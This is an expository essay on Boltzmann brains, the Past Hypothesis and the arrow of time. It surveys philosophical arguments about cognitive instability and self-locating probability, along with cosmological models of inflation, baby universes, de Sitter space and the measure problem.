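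In 1931 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington argued that if the universe is a fluctuation, one that contains mathematical physicists should at any time be as disorganised as their existence allows. Our universe is far more orderly than that. The problem remains even if we consider only fluctuations that contain the whole observable universe exactly as it is today, with an entropy of about $3 \times 10^{104}k$. The early universe had an entropy of only about $10^{88}k$, so a fluctuation that stops at today's state is more probable than one that goes down to a smooth big bang by a factor of about $e^{3 \times 10^{104}}$. In nearly all these fluctuations, the fossils and the background radiation have only just formed, by chance. This is the reversibility objection again, but Boltzmann's hypothesis has no earlier boundary condition to block it.

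Richard Feynman told his first-year students at Caltech that if our order were a fluctuation, we should find a mess whenever we look at a part of the world we have not seen before. We don't, so he concluded that the universe is not a fluctuation. Carroll thinks Feynman concluded this too quickly. An astronomer can point a telescope at the sky again and find the background radiation still there, but in a fluctuating universe nearly all observers who remember making that check have fluctuated into existence with the memory of it. No observer can tell whether they really made the check, because they have only present evidence.

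### Does the hypothesis undermine itself?

Carroll's reason for rejecting such a universe develops Albert's point about records. If we are fluctuations, our memories of experiments and calculations are random and give no support to the physics that led us to that conclusion. Albert calls such a theory "cognitively unstable" because it might be true, but nobody could have good reason to believe it. Carroll therefore proposes giving cosmologies dominated by Boltzmann brains a prior probability close to zero. He rejects the whole cosmology, rather than accepting it and assuming that he is not one of its brains, because no observer in it could check that assumption.

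Elga (2025) argues in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* that the instability is an illusion. In his example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then read on the label that it is "Labelscramble", a drug that makes people hallucinate random text on pill bottles. If you trust your eyes, you will conclude that you took a drug that makes them untrustworthy, but if you then distrust them, you seem to have no reason to think you took it.

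Elga treats this as a problem in Bayesian reasoning, where you start with a prior probability for each hypothesis and shift towards the hypotheses that made the evidence more likely. Suppose you were certain beforehand that the bottle's label was accurate and that only Labelscramble could distort your sight. You would then see those words only if you had taken the drug, so you should be certain that you took it. You can conclude this without being able to read labels, because the experience was more likely with the drug than without it. Suppose instead that the bottle might carry the label of some other real drug, and that Labelscramble makes people see a random string of 100 characters. With 27 characters to choose from, there are about $10^{143}$ such strings, and nearly all are gibberish. A legible label is then almost decisive evidence that you did *not* take Labelscramble, though something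 would still be odd. Your beliefs don't cycle in either case.

Elga argues that if it is reasonable to think yourself an ordinary human even in a universe full of duplicate Boltzmann brains, you can believe that you are a human in such a universe. If you must instead treat yourself as a random pick among your duplicates, you have to weigh being a human in a small universe against being a brain in a large one. Evidence for a large universe would be surprising in a small one. But a random brain could have any jumble of experiences, so experiences as orderly as yours may be far less likely still if you are a brain. If so, you should conclude that the universe is small. Elga finds no plausible assumptions on which you should be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain, and even the implausible ones he tries involve no instability.

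This removes the paradox but not all of Carroll's worry. In the pill case, you know from earlier, reliable experience what drugs and labels are like. Someone who might be a Boltzmann brain has no earlier experience they can trust, so their reasoning depends entirely on prior probabilities, including how likely a random brain is to have particular experiences.

Dogramaci and Schoenfield (2024), in *Why I Am Not A Boltzmann Brain*, use similar reasoning but accept the large universe. Write BB for "I am a Boltzmann brain", OO for "I am an ordinary observer" and E for all one's evidence. Then

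$$\frac{P(BB|E)}{P(OO|E)} = \frac{P(BB)}{P(OO)} \times \frac{P(E|BB)}{P(E|OO)}.$$

If the odds of being a Boltzmann brain start at 1 to 100, the evidence E must be a hundred times likelier for a brain than for an ordinary observer to make the odds even. But E is *less* likely for a brain, whose experiences need not be coherent. So E lowers the odds, even if it also strongly supports a cosmology full of Boltzmann brains. The two results are compatible because evidential support is not transitive. E can support the cosmology, and the cosmology taken alone can make it likelier that I am a brain, even though E as a whole makes it less likely.

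They mainly target the principle of indifference behind the sceptical argument, which requires equal confidence that one occupies each position in a given universe that fits one's evidence. They combine it with the premise that a Boltzmann brain's random experiences give it no information about cosmology. Together these imply that no evidence could make it more than 50 per cent probable that the vast majority of minds with that evidence are Boltzmann brains, *even if one supposes that one is an ordinary observer*. An astronomer with working eyes could seem to see a universe full of Boltzmann brains and still not be entitled to believe in them, which is a good reason to doubt the principle.

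However, Dogramaci and Schoenfield assume that we are probably ordinary observers. Their argument reassures people who held that view and then worried about new cosmological evidence, but it gives no independent reason for the view. They also use "ordinary observer" to mean only someone who is not badly deceived about the nearby surroundings. They say they are not defending any claims about the origin of our galaxy, and the Past Hypothesis is a claim of that kind.

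### A bubble with a real history

Chen (2020), in *Time's Arrow and Self-Locating Probability*, constructs a fluctuation that takes advantage of this gap. He starts from a difficulty for the Past Hypothesis. If the universe lasts long enough, later fluctuations will produce copies of us with the same memories. Albert's package assigns a probability to every history of the world, but not to where we are in that history. To conclude that we live before the first equilibrium, we need a further postulate that assigns all the probability to that era. Chen calls such probabilities self-locating, and he argues that a believer in fluctuations is equally free to postulate them.

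The believer can then put us in what Chen calls a Boltzmann bubble: the smallest fluctuation that gives the surroundings we observe the entropy and correlations that the Past Hypothesis would lead us to expect, such as left shoes coming with right shoes and portraits resembling their sitters. Everywhere else the universe is in equilibrium. Chen defines the bubble by reference to the Past Hypothesis, but he argues that this doesn't make the bubble theory more complicated, because a theory's simplicity depends on its intrinsic properties, not on the words we use to introduce it.

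The bubble hypothesis is not unstable, because the bubble's history can reach back a few centuries. The experiments that support our physics then really took place, and the books about them are genuine records. Someone who believes in the bubble can still accept the physics and rejects only the remote past, including the dinosaurs and the big bang. The bubble is therefore a counterexample to the premise Albert relied on, that anyone who doubts the Past Hypothesis must also distrust the evidence for the laws.

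The bubble loses the main attraction of Boltzmann's idea, though, because it is a competing postulate and not a prediction of statistical mechanics. A dip with centuries of real history has to be deeper than one that only seems to have such a history, so by the fluctuation formula it is far rarer, and only the added postulate puts us inside it. Chen claims that the two theories tie because they fit the same evidence and are about equally simple. He also assumes that the universe fluctuates, which is an open question that depends on whether its space of possible states is finite.

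### If simplicity favours a low-entropy past, why not a low-entropy future?

In a draft paper, *Boltzmannian Skepticism about the Past and the Future*, Dogramaci argues that favouring the Past Hypothesis over the bubble hypothesis on grounds of simplicity only moves the problem into the future. He grants that we know our immediate surroundings and recent past, so his argument does not concern Boltzmann brains. The uniform measure, conditioned on everything we observe, still makes the Past Hypothesis extremely improbable. The bubble hypothesis predicts our evidence equally well, so only a higher prior probability could favour the Past Hypothesis. Dogramaci thinks that simplicity, in a broad sense, is the only available ground for one.

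He then defines a Future Hypothesis, which says that the universe will return to a low-entropy state as far in the future as its low-entropy beginning is in the past. On this hypothesis, entropy peaks today, and from now on adults will shrink into children and omelettes will turn back into eggs. Under time-symmetric laws, this ending is as simple as the low-entropy beginning. The hypothesis also accounts for the correlations we see now. If most of the balls on a frictionless pool table are on one side, they may have spread out from a neat rack, or they may be about to form one.

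One might object that we have watched ice melt, which the Past Hypothesis predicts and the Future Hypothesis does not. Dogramaci concedes this but calls it irrelevant, because the two hypotheses are compatible. The Future Hypothesis competes with the ordinary high-entropy future. Both futures fit the past and all the present evidence, including the melted ice, equally well, so only their prior probabilities can separate them. If a low-entropy past has a higher prior than the bubble because it has low entropy at more times, then a low-entropy future has a higher prior than a high-entropy one for the same reason.

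Dogramaci contrasts this with Chen's 2025 paper *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, where simplicity does favour the Past Hypothesis. Chen argues that many boundary conditions would produce detailed correlations, but that the Past Hypothesis is among the few simple and explanatory enough to be fundamental laws. Dogramaci replies that the Future Hypothesis could equally well be a boundary condition and a law.

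A defender of Chen could answer that one boundary condition is simpler than two. Given the Past Hypothesis and the Statistical Postulate, an ordinary future follows with overwhelming probability, without further assumptions. The Future Hypothesis would be a second fundamental law that explains nothing more, and it can't replace the Past Hypothesis because it explains the melting ice poorly. Counting boundary conditions seems a better measure of simplicity than counting the times at which entropy is low. But it helps Chen only if the Past Hypothesis is also simpler than the bubble, and neither philosopher has an exact standard for that comparison.

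Dogramaci himself sees three exits:

1. **Any coherent set of prior probabilities is rational.** We may then believe the Past Hypothesis, but flat-earthers are just as rational as we are.
2. **We may simply extrapolate the rise in entropy that we observe.** This means going from melting ice and eroding dunes to the whole universe, and from there back through 14 billion years. Dogramaci finds that a flimsy foundation for a cosmology, and notes that it has to explain away the growth of flowers and anthills. It also leaves unclear why we need Boltzmann's argument about the future.
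3. **The laws are not time-symmetric after all.** In some versions of quantum theory, for example, wave functions collapse spontaneously, and one cannot run Boltzmann's argument backwards.

He considers the third the "least bad", though he is uneasy about letting the wish to avoid scepticism settle a question of physics. Albert, who has defended collapse theories, holds that even they need the Past Hypothesis. Gryb and Friederich object that there is no evidence for such strongly asymmetric laws, except perhaps the arrow of time itself, and that the nearly symmetric laws we have are extremely successful.

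### Which moment should we condition on?

Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, ask how much of this dispute statistical physics can settle. They treat the universe's entropy as a Markov process, a random process in which the present value screens off the past: once we know it, earlier values tell us nothing more about later ones. The process works in the same way at all times and in both directions:

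$$P(S_{t+u}=a \mid S_t=b) = P(S_{t-u}=a \mid S_t=b).$$

If entropy is low at time t, it is probably higher both before and after t. The process governing entropy does not single out any t, so the choice must be made on other grounds, and in this framework the rival hypotheses differ only in that choice. If we condition only on the low entropy of the big bang, we get the Past Hypothesis, in which entropy has risen ever since. If we condition only on today's entropy, we get the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis. We could also condition only on the entropy in the year 1000. Entropy then has its minimum in that year, so records of the last thousand years are reliable, but the apparent history before it is an illusion. This is a Boltzmann bubble, and moving its date back far enough leads to the big bang.

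Wolpert and his co-authors hold that we should condition on everything we have good reason to believe, and today's entropy is at least as well known as the entropy of the big bang. For a time t between two moments with known entropies a and b, the process gives

$$P(S_t=c \mid a, b) = \frac{P(a \mid c)\,P(c \mid b)}{P(a \mid b)},$$

where each factor on the right is an ordinary one-moment probability for the relevant interval. The result depends on the numbers. If today's entropy is close to what a universe relaxing from its big bang should have reached by now, the expected entropy has risen all the way. If it is well below that, the expected entropy climbed above today's value and has recently been falling, so the second law would have failed in the recent past while still holding over longer periods. In either case entropy rises from now on. The authors do not work out which case is ours.

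Their criticism that the Past Hypothesis ignores present data does not apply to Albert's version, which conditions on both the initial macrostate and whatever we know about the present. Their model also describes the universe only by its entropy, whereas Albert's postulate refers to a specific macrostate and our evidence consists of detailed records. The close formal similarity between the hypotheses therefore holds only when the universe is described by its entropy alone.

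Wolpert and colleagues argue that the only reason to prefer the Past Hypothesis is our trust in observations of the big bang. Before astronomers made those observations in the early twentieth century, they say, the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis deserved as much credence as the second law. But we have those observations only as present records, and the only way Wolpert and colleagues know to justify trusting records is to assume the second law. They do not claim that we are Boltzmann brains, or that the Past Hypothesis or the second law is false. They also deny that cognitive instability refutes the Boltzmann-brain hypothesis, because a contradiction in a chain of reasoning shows that at least one of its probabilities is wrong, but not which one. They do not dispute the role of cosmology or examine which cosmological models would produce Boltzmann brains.

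## Inflation, baby universes and the measure problem

Many attempts to explain the low-entropy beginning place the big bang inside a much longer cosmic history, so it matters which cosmological models produce Boltzmann brains. Most of these attempts also rely on inflation, the proposed phase of very rapid early expansion.

### How inflation smooths a region

In the simplest models, a field called the inflaton fills a small patch of space evenly and stores a great deal of potential energy there. General relativity links the density ρ to the Hubble parameter H, the rate at which distances grow in proportion to their size:

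$$H^2 = \frac{8\pi G}{3}\rho.$$

Ordinary matter thins out as space expands, so ρ and H fall, but the inflaton's energy density barely changes, so H stays nearly constant and distances grow as $e^{Ht}$. Carroll and Chen (2004), in *Spontaneous Inflation and the Origin of the Arrow of Time*, describe a patch about a million Planck lengths ($10^{-29}$ metres) across. If distances grow by a factor of $e^{60}$, about $10^{26}$, the patch ends up a millimetre or two wide. The expansion stretches any lumps until they are too faint and too wide to notice, and flattens the curvature of space. The inflaton's energy then turns into hot particles, and the hot big bang follows.

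### Why the inflating patch is itself special

Penrose objected that this only moves the problem to an earlier time, and William Unruh, Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald later made similar arguments. Carroll and Chen estimate the entropy of the inflating patch at about $10^{12}k$, while the smooth hot gas it produces has about $10^{88}k$. If one drew the universe's first microstate at random, a smooth hot universe that had never inflated would therefore be about $e^{10^{88}}$ times as probable as an inflating patch.

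This seems wrong at first, because the patch is tiny and simple while the later universe is huge and complicated. But they are the same system at two times, so Liouville's theorem applies. The microstates that begin with inflation take up no more phase-space volume today than they did at the start. Today's universe has an entropy of about $3 \times 10^{104}k$, so at most a fraction

$$\frac{e^{10^{12}}}{e^{3 \times 10^{104}}}$$

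of the microstates that look like it can have come from an inflating patch. If we ran a typical one backwards, matter would collapse into black holes. It would not gather itself into a smooth inflaton field that climbs back up to high energy. No dynamics that preserves volume can turn most initial states into a few smooth ones.

The calculation assumes that the patch already contained every degree of freedom of the universe it became. Most of these would at first be waves far shorter than the Planck length, and each would have to start in its lowest-energy state. If expansion creates new degrees of freedom instead, the patch may have had nearly as much entropy as it could hold. Carroll and Chen take this possibility seriously, but accepting it means giving up the reversible dynamics that created the puzzle. Like Penrose's number, the calculation also assumes a random draw from phase space,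 and there is no more evidence for that assumption here. Inflation may well have happened, but it does not make a low-entropy beginning likely.

### Wallace's proposal: a vacuum at the beginning

Wallace proposes the initial state that inflationary cosmology already uses, the local quantum vacuum, as the Past Hypothesis. He does not try to explain why the universe would be likely to begin in this state.

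In ordinary flat space, the vacuum is the quantum state of lowest energy, and it never changes. An expanding space has no such permanent state, but physicists can define a state that matches the vacuum at one instant. The expansion then turns this state into a superposition of many arrangements of matter, each with its dense regions in different places, although the superposition as a whole stays perfectly uniform. The Born rule of quantum theory gives each arrangement a probability, and the resulting statistics agree with the pattern in the microwave background.

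Albert needed the Statistical Postulate because a macrostate does not specify the exact microstate. The local vacuum is a single exact state, so it needs no measure over microstates. It also does not depend on a macrostate, unlike the initial state in Chen's Wentaculus. On Wallace's view, the probabilities in statistical mechanics, including those for melting ice, would be quantum probabilities magnified by chaotic motion.

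He acknowledges the proposal's weak points. Physicists first chose this state largely because it was the simplest, though no other has fitted the data better. They know almost nothing about the still earlier Planck epoch, when the idea of a definite spacetime breaks down. Some statistical behaviour, such as the motion of stars in a galaxy, is hard to trace back to quantum uncertainty. In the de Broglie–Bohm version of quantum theory, where particles also have exact positions, a probability distribution over the initial positions still plays the role of the Statistical Postulate. The Past Hypothesis becomes exact under this proposal but is still a postulate.

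### Entropy without a maximum

Carroll and Chen do want to derive the low-entropy beginning. Boltzmann's universe spends nearly all its time in equilibrium because its entropy has a maximum, but they argue that our universe's entropy has none. They compare entropy to the position of a particle on a slope that descends for ever. The particle climbs from far away, turns round and goes back down, so its distance from the turning point shrinks until it gets there and grows afterwards. If entropy behaves like that distance, almost every moment has an arrow of time.

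Gravity makes it plausible that entropy can always grow. A large cloud of gas can collapse into a black hole, which then slowly evaporates into radiation with even more entropy. As space expands, the radiation spreads out and each particle has more phase space available to it. Carroll and Chen conclude that high-entropy states look like nearly empty space, which has very little entropy per cubic metre but a total that can always increase.

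With a positive vacuum energy, the emptying universe approaches de Sitter space. This has a temperature of about $10^{-30}$ kelvin, so the fields in it fluctuate. Very rarely, the inflaton in some tiny patch jumps to about a thousand times the value that ordinary inflation requires. Carroll and Chen put the chance of this in one small region of spacetime at about

$$10^{-10^{10^{56}}},$$

and they suspect that this is the smallest positive number in the history of physics. It only has to be greater than zero, because de Sitter space provides unlimited volume and time.

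At such high values, the inflaton's quantum jumps are as large as its steady roll downhill. Space expands faster where the field jumps up, so inflation always continues somewhere. When the field rolls down in a region, inflation stops there and the region has a hot big bang, as ours did. From outside, the original patch would look like a small black hole. The new universe growing inside it is commonly called a "baby universe".

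This process works the same way in both directions of time. If we start from any ordinary state of the parent universe and follow the laws backwards, space again empties out and occasionally inflates. Entropy is lowest somewhere in the middle and rises in both directions. Observers on the far side of that minimum have an arrow of time opposite to ours, so they place us in their past, just as we place them in ours.

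Penrose's objection also applies here in a new form, since a hot big bang has more entropy than an inflating patch and might be expected to arise by fluctuation more often. Carroll and Chen reply that the fluctuation starts from empty de Sitter space and is not a random draw from all of phase space. They argue that a single wave in the inflaton field can jump more easily than countless particles can assemble into a smooth hot gas. They do not calculate the chance that a hot big bang forms directly, so the comparison rests on plausibility alone. They also argue that inflation produces infinitely many observers, so nearly all observers should find inflation in their past, but this requires a way to compare infinite numbers. Their scenario also needs infinitely many degrees of freedom to settle into their lowest-energy states as space empties, which they list as an unsolved problem.

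### A gas with an arrow in both directions

Goldstein, Tumulka and Zanghì (2016), in *Is the Hypothesis About a Low Entropy Initial State of the Universe …*, use a model of Carroll's to ask whether such an arrow is compatible with the reversibility objection. N particles of unit mass fly freely through infinite space without touching. If E is their total energy, their average squared distance from the centre of mass is

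$$y(t) = \frac{2E}{N}(t-\tau)^2 + \alpha.$$

Every history therefore has one moment, τ, when the gas is most compact. If we describe the gas by its size y alone, its entropy is

$$S = \frac{3N-5}{2}\,k\log y + \text{constant},$$

which falls until τ and rises afterwards. No history lacks an arrow of time, and nobody has had to choose a special initial state.

Yet the reversibility objection still seems to apply. In a simplified version of the model, more than 99 per cent of the microstates with any given size lie within two units of time of τ, so a gas of that size has probably just passed its minimum or is about to reach it. But if we follow one history from 1,000 units before τ to 1,000 units after it, the four units around τ make up only 0.2 per cent of the total. Both calculations are correct, and they don't conflict because the phase space has infinite volume, so they can't be combined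 into one probability over all of it. A cutoff makes the volume finite, but a maximum size favours moments near τ, while a maximum time favours moments far from it.

Goldstein and colleagues hold that a theory explains the arrow of time if nearly all its histories have one, so they conclude that no Past Hypothesis is necessary. However, the arrow in this model depends on describing the gas only by its size. They note that with the more detailed description physicists normally use for gases, the entropy would never change. The absence of a maximum entropy also shows only that entropy used to be lower, not that it was ever as low as in our smooth early universe. Carroll and Chen need inflation to explain entropy that low.

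### Barbour's Janus point and Penrose's aeons

Julian Barbour, Tim Koslowski and Flavio Mercati found a similar pattern in a model with gravity. Their particles attract one another by Newton's law, and their total energy E is not negative. If T is the kinetic energy and I the moment of inertia, which measures the overall size of the system, then

$$\frac{d^2I}{dt^2} \propto T + E \geq 0.$$

The system therefore shrinks to a single minimum size and then grows again. Barbour calls this minimum the Janus point, after the Roman god with two faces. The particles are spread most evenly near it and gather into clumps in both directions of time. The model has no special boundary condition in the past, but it requires a space without walls and enough energy to expand for ever.

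Penrose's later theory, conformal cyclic cosmology, places the special condition at a join between universes. It describes an endless series of "aeons", each of which starts with a big bang and ends in nearly empty, exponentially expanding space. If only massless particles remain at the end, nothing there can serve as a clock or a ruler. Penrose argues that one can then rescale the infinitely large end of one aeon into the infinitely small beginning of the next. Requiring a smooth join makes the Weyl curvature vanish at each big bang. To keep entropy from building up over many aeons, he assumes that black holes destroy information and so shrink the available phase space, which means the dynamics no longer preserve phase-space volume. The theory also requires particles such as electrons to lose their mass eventually, and there is no evidence that they do.

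### Boltzmann brains in de Sitter space

The nearly empty space that gives rise to baby universes should also give rise to Boltzmann brains. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind (2002), in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, showed how serious this problem is by considering only the part of de Sitter space with which one observer can exchange signals. A horizon surrounds this region and limits its entropy to about $10^{120}k$. Like Poincaré's confined particles, a system with finite entropy eventually returns close to every earlier state. For this region, that takes a time of order $e^{10^{120}}$.

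Some of these returns start inflation again, but far more produce worlds like ours without it. Dyson and colleagues estimate that about $e^{10^{100}}$ microstates look like today's universe, and that only $e^{10^{10}}$ of them could have come from an inflating patch, while the others need a long chain of coincidences. They also imagine a universe with our chemical elements but with background radiation at 10 kelvin instead of 2.7. In a normal history, the extra heat would have destroyed fragile nuclei early on. But the warmer universe has more microstates than ours, so it would appear far more often. This is Eddington's objection to Boltzmann, with de Sitter space in place of the gas. Dyson and colleagues suggest that we may not live in a world with a true cosmological constant.

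Carroll and Chen avoid these returns by assuming infinitely many degrees of freedom, but that alone does not eliminate Boltzmann brains. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (De Simone, Guth and colleagues, 2008) considers a region that expands along with space. Its hot big bang leads to a finite number of ordinary observers. Its volume then keeps growing as $e^{3Ht}$, and brains form at a tiny but constant rate per unit volume, so their number has no limit. Brains should also form far more often than baby universes. With Carroll's figure of $10^{66}k$, a brain has a probability of about $e^{-10^{66}}$, far greater than the chance of a jump into inflation. A baby universe contains infinitely many ordinary observers, but there are also infinitely many brains.

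In *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations* (2014), Kimberly Boddy, Carroll and Jason Pollack argue that Boltzmann brains may never form. If there are infinitely many possible quantum states, de Sitter space settles into one that does not change. Measuring that state would give random results, but nothing is there to measure it, so no events take place. The same reasoning seems to rule out the jumps that start baby universes in Carroll's earlier model.

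### Counting infinitely many observers

Whole numbers show why it is hard to compare infinite totals. Suppose the odd numbers are ordinary observers and the even numbers are Boltzmann brains. In the natural order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, …, the share of odd numbers approaches 1/2. If two odd numbers come before each even one, as in 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …, every number still appears exactly once, but the share of odd numbers approaches 2/3. Other orders give other answers. An eternally inflating universe contains infinitely many observers of both kinds, and the measure problem is that physicists have no agreed order in which to count them.

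De Simone and colleagues propose ordering events by how much space has expanded when they occur. They follow imaginary dust particles from a patch of inflating space and define scale-factor time as t = ln a, where a is the factor by which distances between the particles have grown. They count everything that happens before a cutoff time. As the cutoff goes to infinity, the ratio of Boltzmann brains to ordinary observers approaches a finite value.

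Their equation for how space passes between different kinds of vacuum shows what this value depends on. Let κ be the rate at which our vacuum decays into others and Γ the rate at which it produces brains, both for a region of size 1/H over a time 1/H. Ordinary observers live only in newly formed regions, while brains keep appearing for as long as the vacuum lasts. Within our kind of vacuum, this gives roughly

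$$\frac{\text{brains}}{\text{ordinary observers}} \sim \frac{\Gamma}{\kappa - q},$$

where q is no larger than the decay rate of the longest-lived vacuum. (The number of ordinary observers in each new region also matters, but it is negligible next to such extreme rates.) To avoid being dominated by brains, our vacuum must decay faster than it produces them, and other vacua that can produce brains must meet similar conditions.

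With Carroll's figure, a lifetime well below $e^{10^{66}}$ times 1/H would be short enough. The physicist Don Page had earlier concluded that the vacuum should decay within about 20 billion years, because otherwise the remaining volume would keep growing. These limits differ enormously because they use different methods of counting. De Simone and colleagues also reject any measure by which brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers. That test is reasonable, but a measure chosen this way cannot then be evidence that we are ordinary observers.

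### Will our universe become de Sitter space?

Whether our future is de Sitter space depends on dark energy, the unknown cause of today's accelerating expansion. It is if dark energy is the constant energy of a stable vacuum. In March 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. When the team combined its map with measurements of the microwave background and supernovae, changing dark energy fit the data better than a constant. The significance was 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue, which is below the five that physicists usually require for a discovery.

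Even a certain detection of changing dark energy would not settle the distant future. Dark energy could level off at a smaller positive value, which would still lead to de Sitter space. It could also fall to zero or below, in which case our region would not become de Sitter space or produce Boltzmann brains without end. But Carroll and Chen warn that their own scenario, which uses de Sitter space to start inflation, might be irrelevant if dark energy changes.

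### Is the beginning atypical?

A measure problem also arises for whole universes, since calling the beginning "atypical" requires a measure over possible universes. Gryb and Friederich report that published estimates of the probability of inflation differ by up to 85 orders of magnitude, even for perfectly uniform universes.

In *New Difficulties for the Past Hypothesis* (2021), which became a chapter of *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, Sean Gryb traces part of the trouble to the universe's overall size. Take a uniform, spatially flat universe with a cosmological constant Λ and a field φ that has potential energy U. In suitable units its equations are

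$$3H^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\varphi^2 + U(\varphi) + \Lambda, \qquad \ddot\varphi + 3H\dot\varphi + \frac{dU}{d\varphi} = 0.$$

The equations contain the expansion rate H but not the size of the universe. We can compare a planet's orbit with a ruler, but if everything, including the ruler, were larger by the same factor, we couldn't detect the change. The uniform measure still counts universes that differ only in size as distinct.

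Gryb concludes that defenders of the Past Hypothesis face a dilemma. If they keep the uniform measure, they count states as different when they are not. If they remove size from the description, the remaining volumes are no longer constant in time. Which states are rare then depends on when one counts them, so saying that the universe went from an atypical state to typical ones no longer explains much. This is a serious problem for Penrose's number and for his objection to inflation. It is less serious for Wallace's vacuum, which is one specific state whether or not it is atypical.

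Gryb and Friederich build their own explanation on the description without size. The term $3H\dot\varphi$ acts like friction, but H changes sign when time is reversed, so the laws remain symmetric. As with friction, many different histories can approach the same final state, called an attractor. In their cosmological model, the big bang is a Janus point and the attractor is de Sitter space. H falls from infinity at the big bang towards $\sqrt{\Lambda/3}$, its value in de Sitter space, so late observers find rapid expansion and cooling in their past. They address the early universe's smoothness with a separate model of gravitating particles. Once size is removed, states near that model's Janus point are completely or nearly uniform, depending on the measure, and clumps grow towards the attractors.

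Nobody has yet obtained both results from one model. The position of the Janus point and the exact degree of smoothness both depend on the choice of measure, so the ambiguity that Gryb criticises remains. Gryb and Friederich have not yet derived the asymmetry of records or developed a quantum version of the theory. The quantity that stands in for entropy in their models measures distance from the Janus point and does not count microstates, so the models are still far from explaining why an ice cube melts. Their attractor is also the de Sitter space that may fill with Boltzmann brains, a subject that Gryb's thesis leaves for future work.
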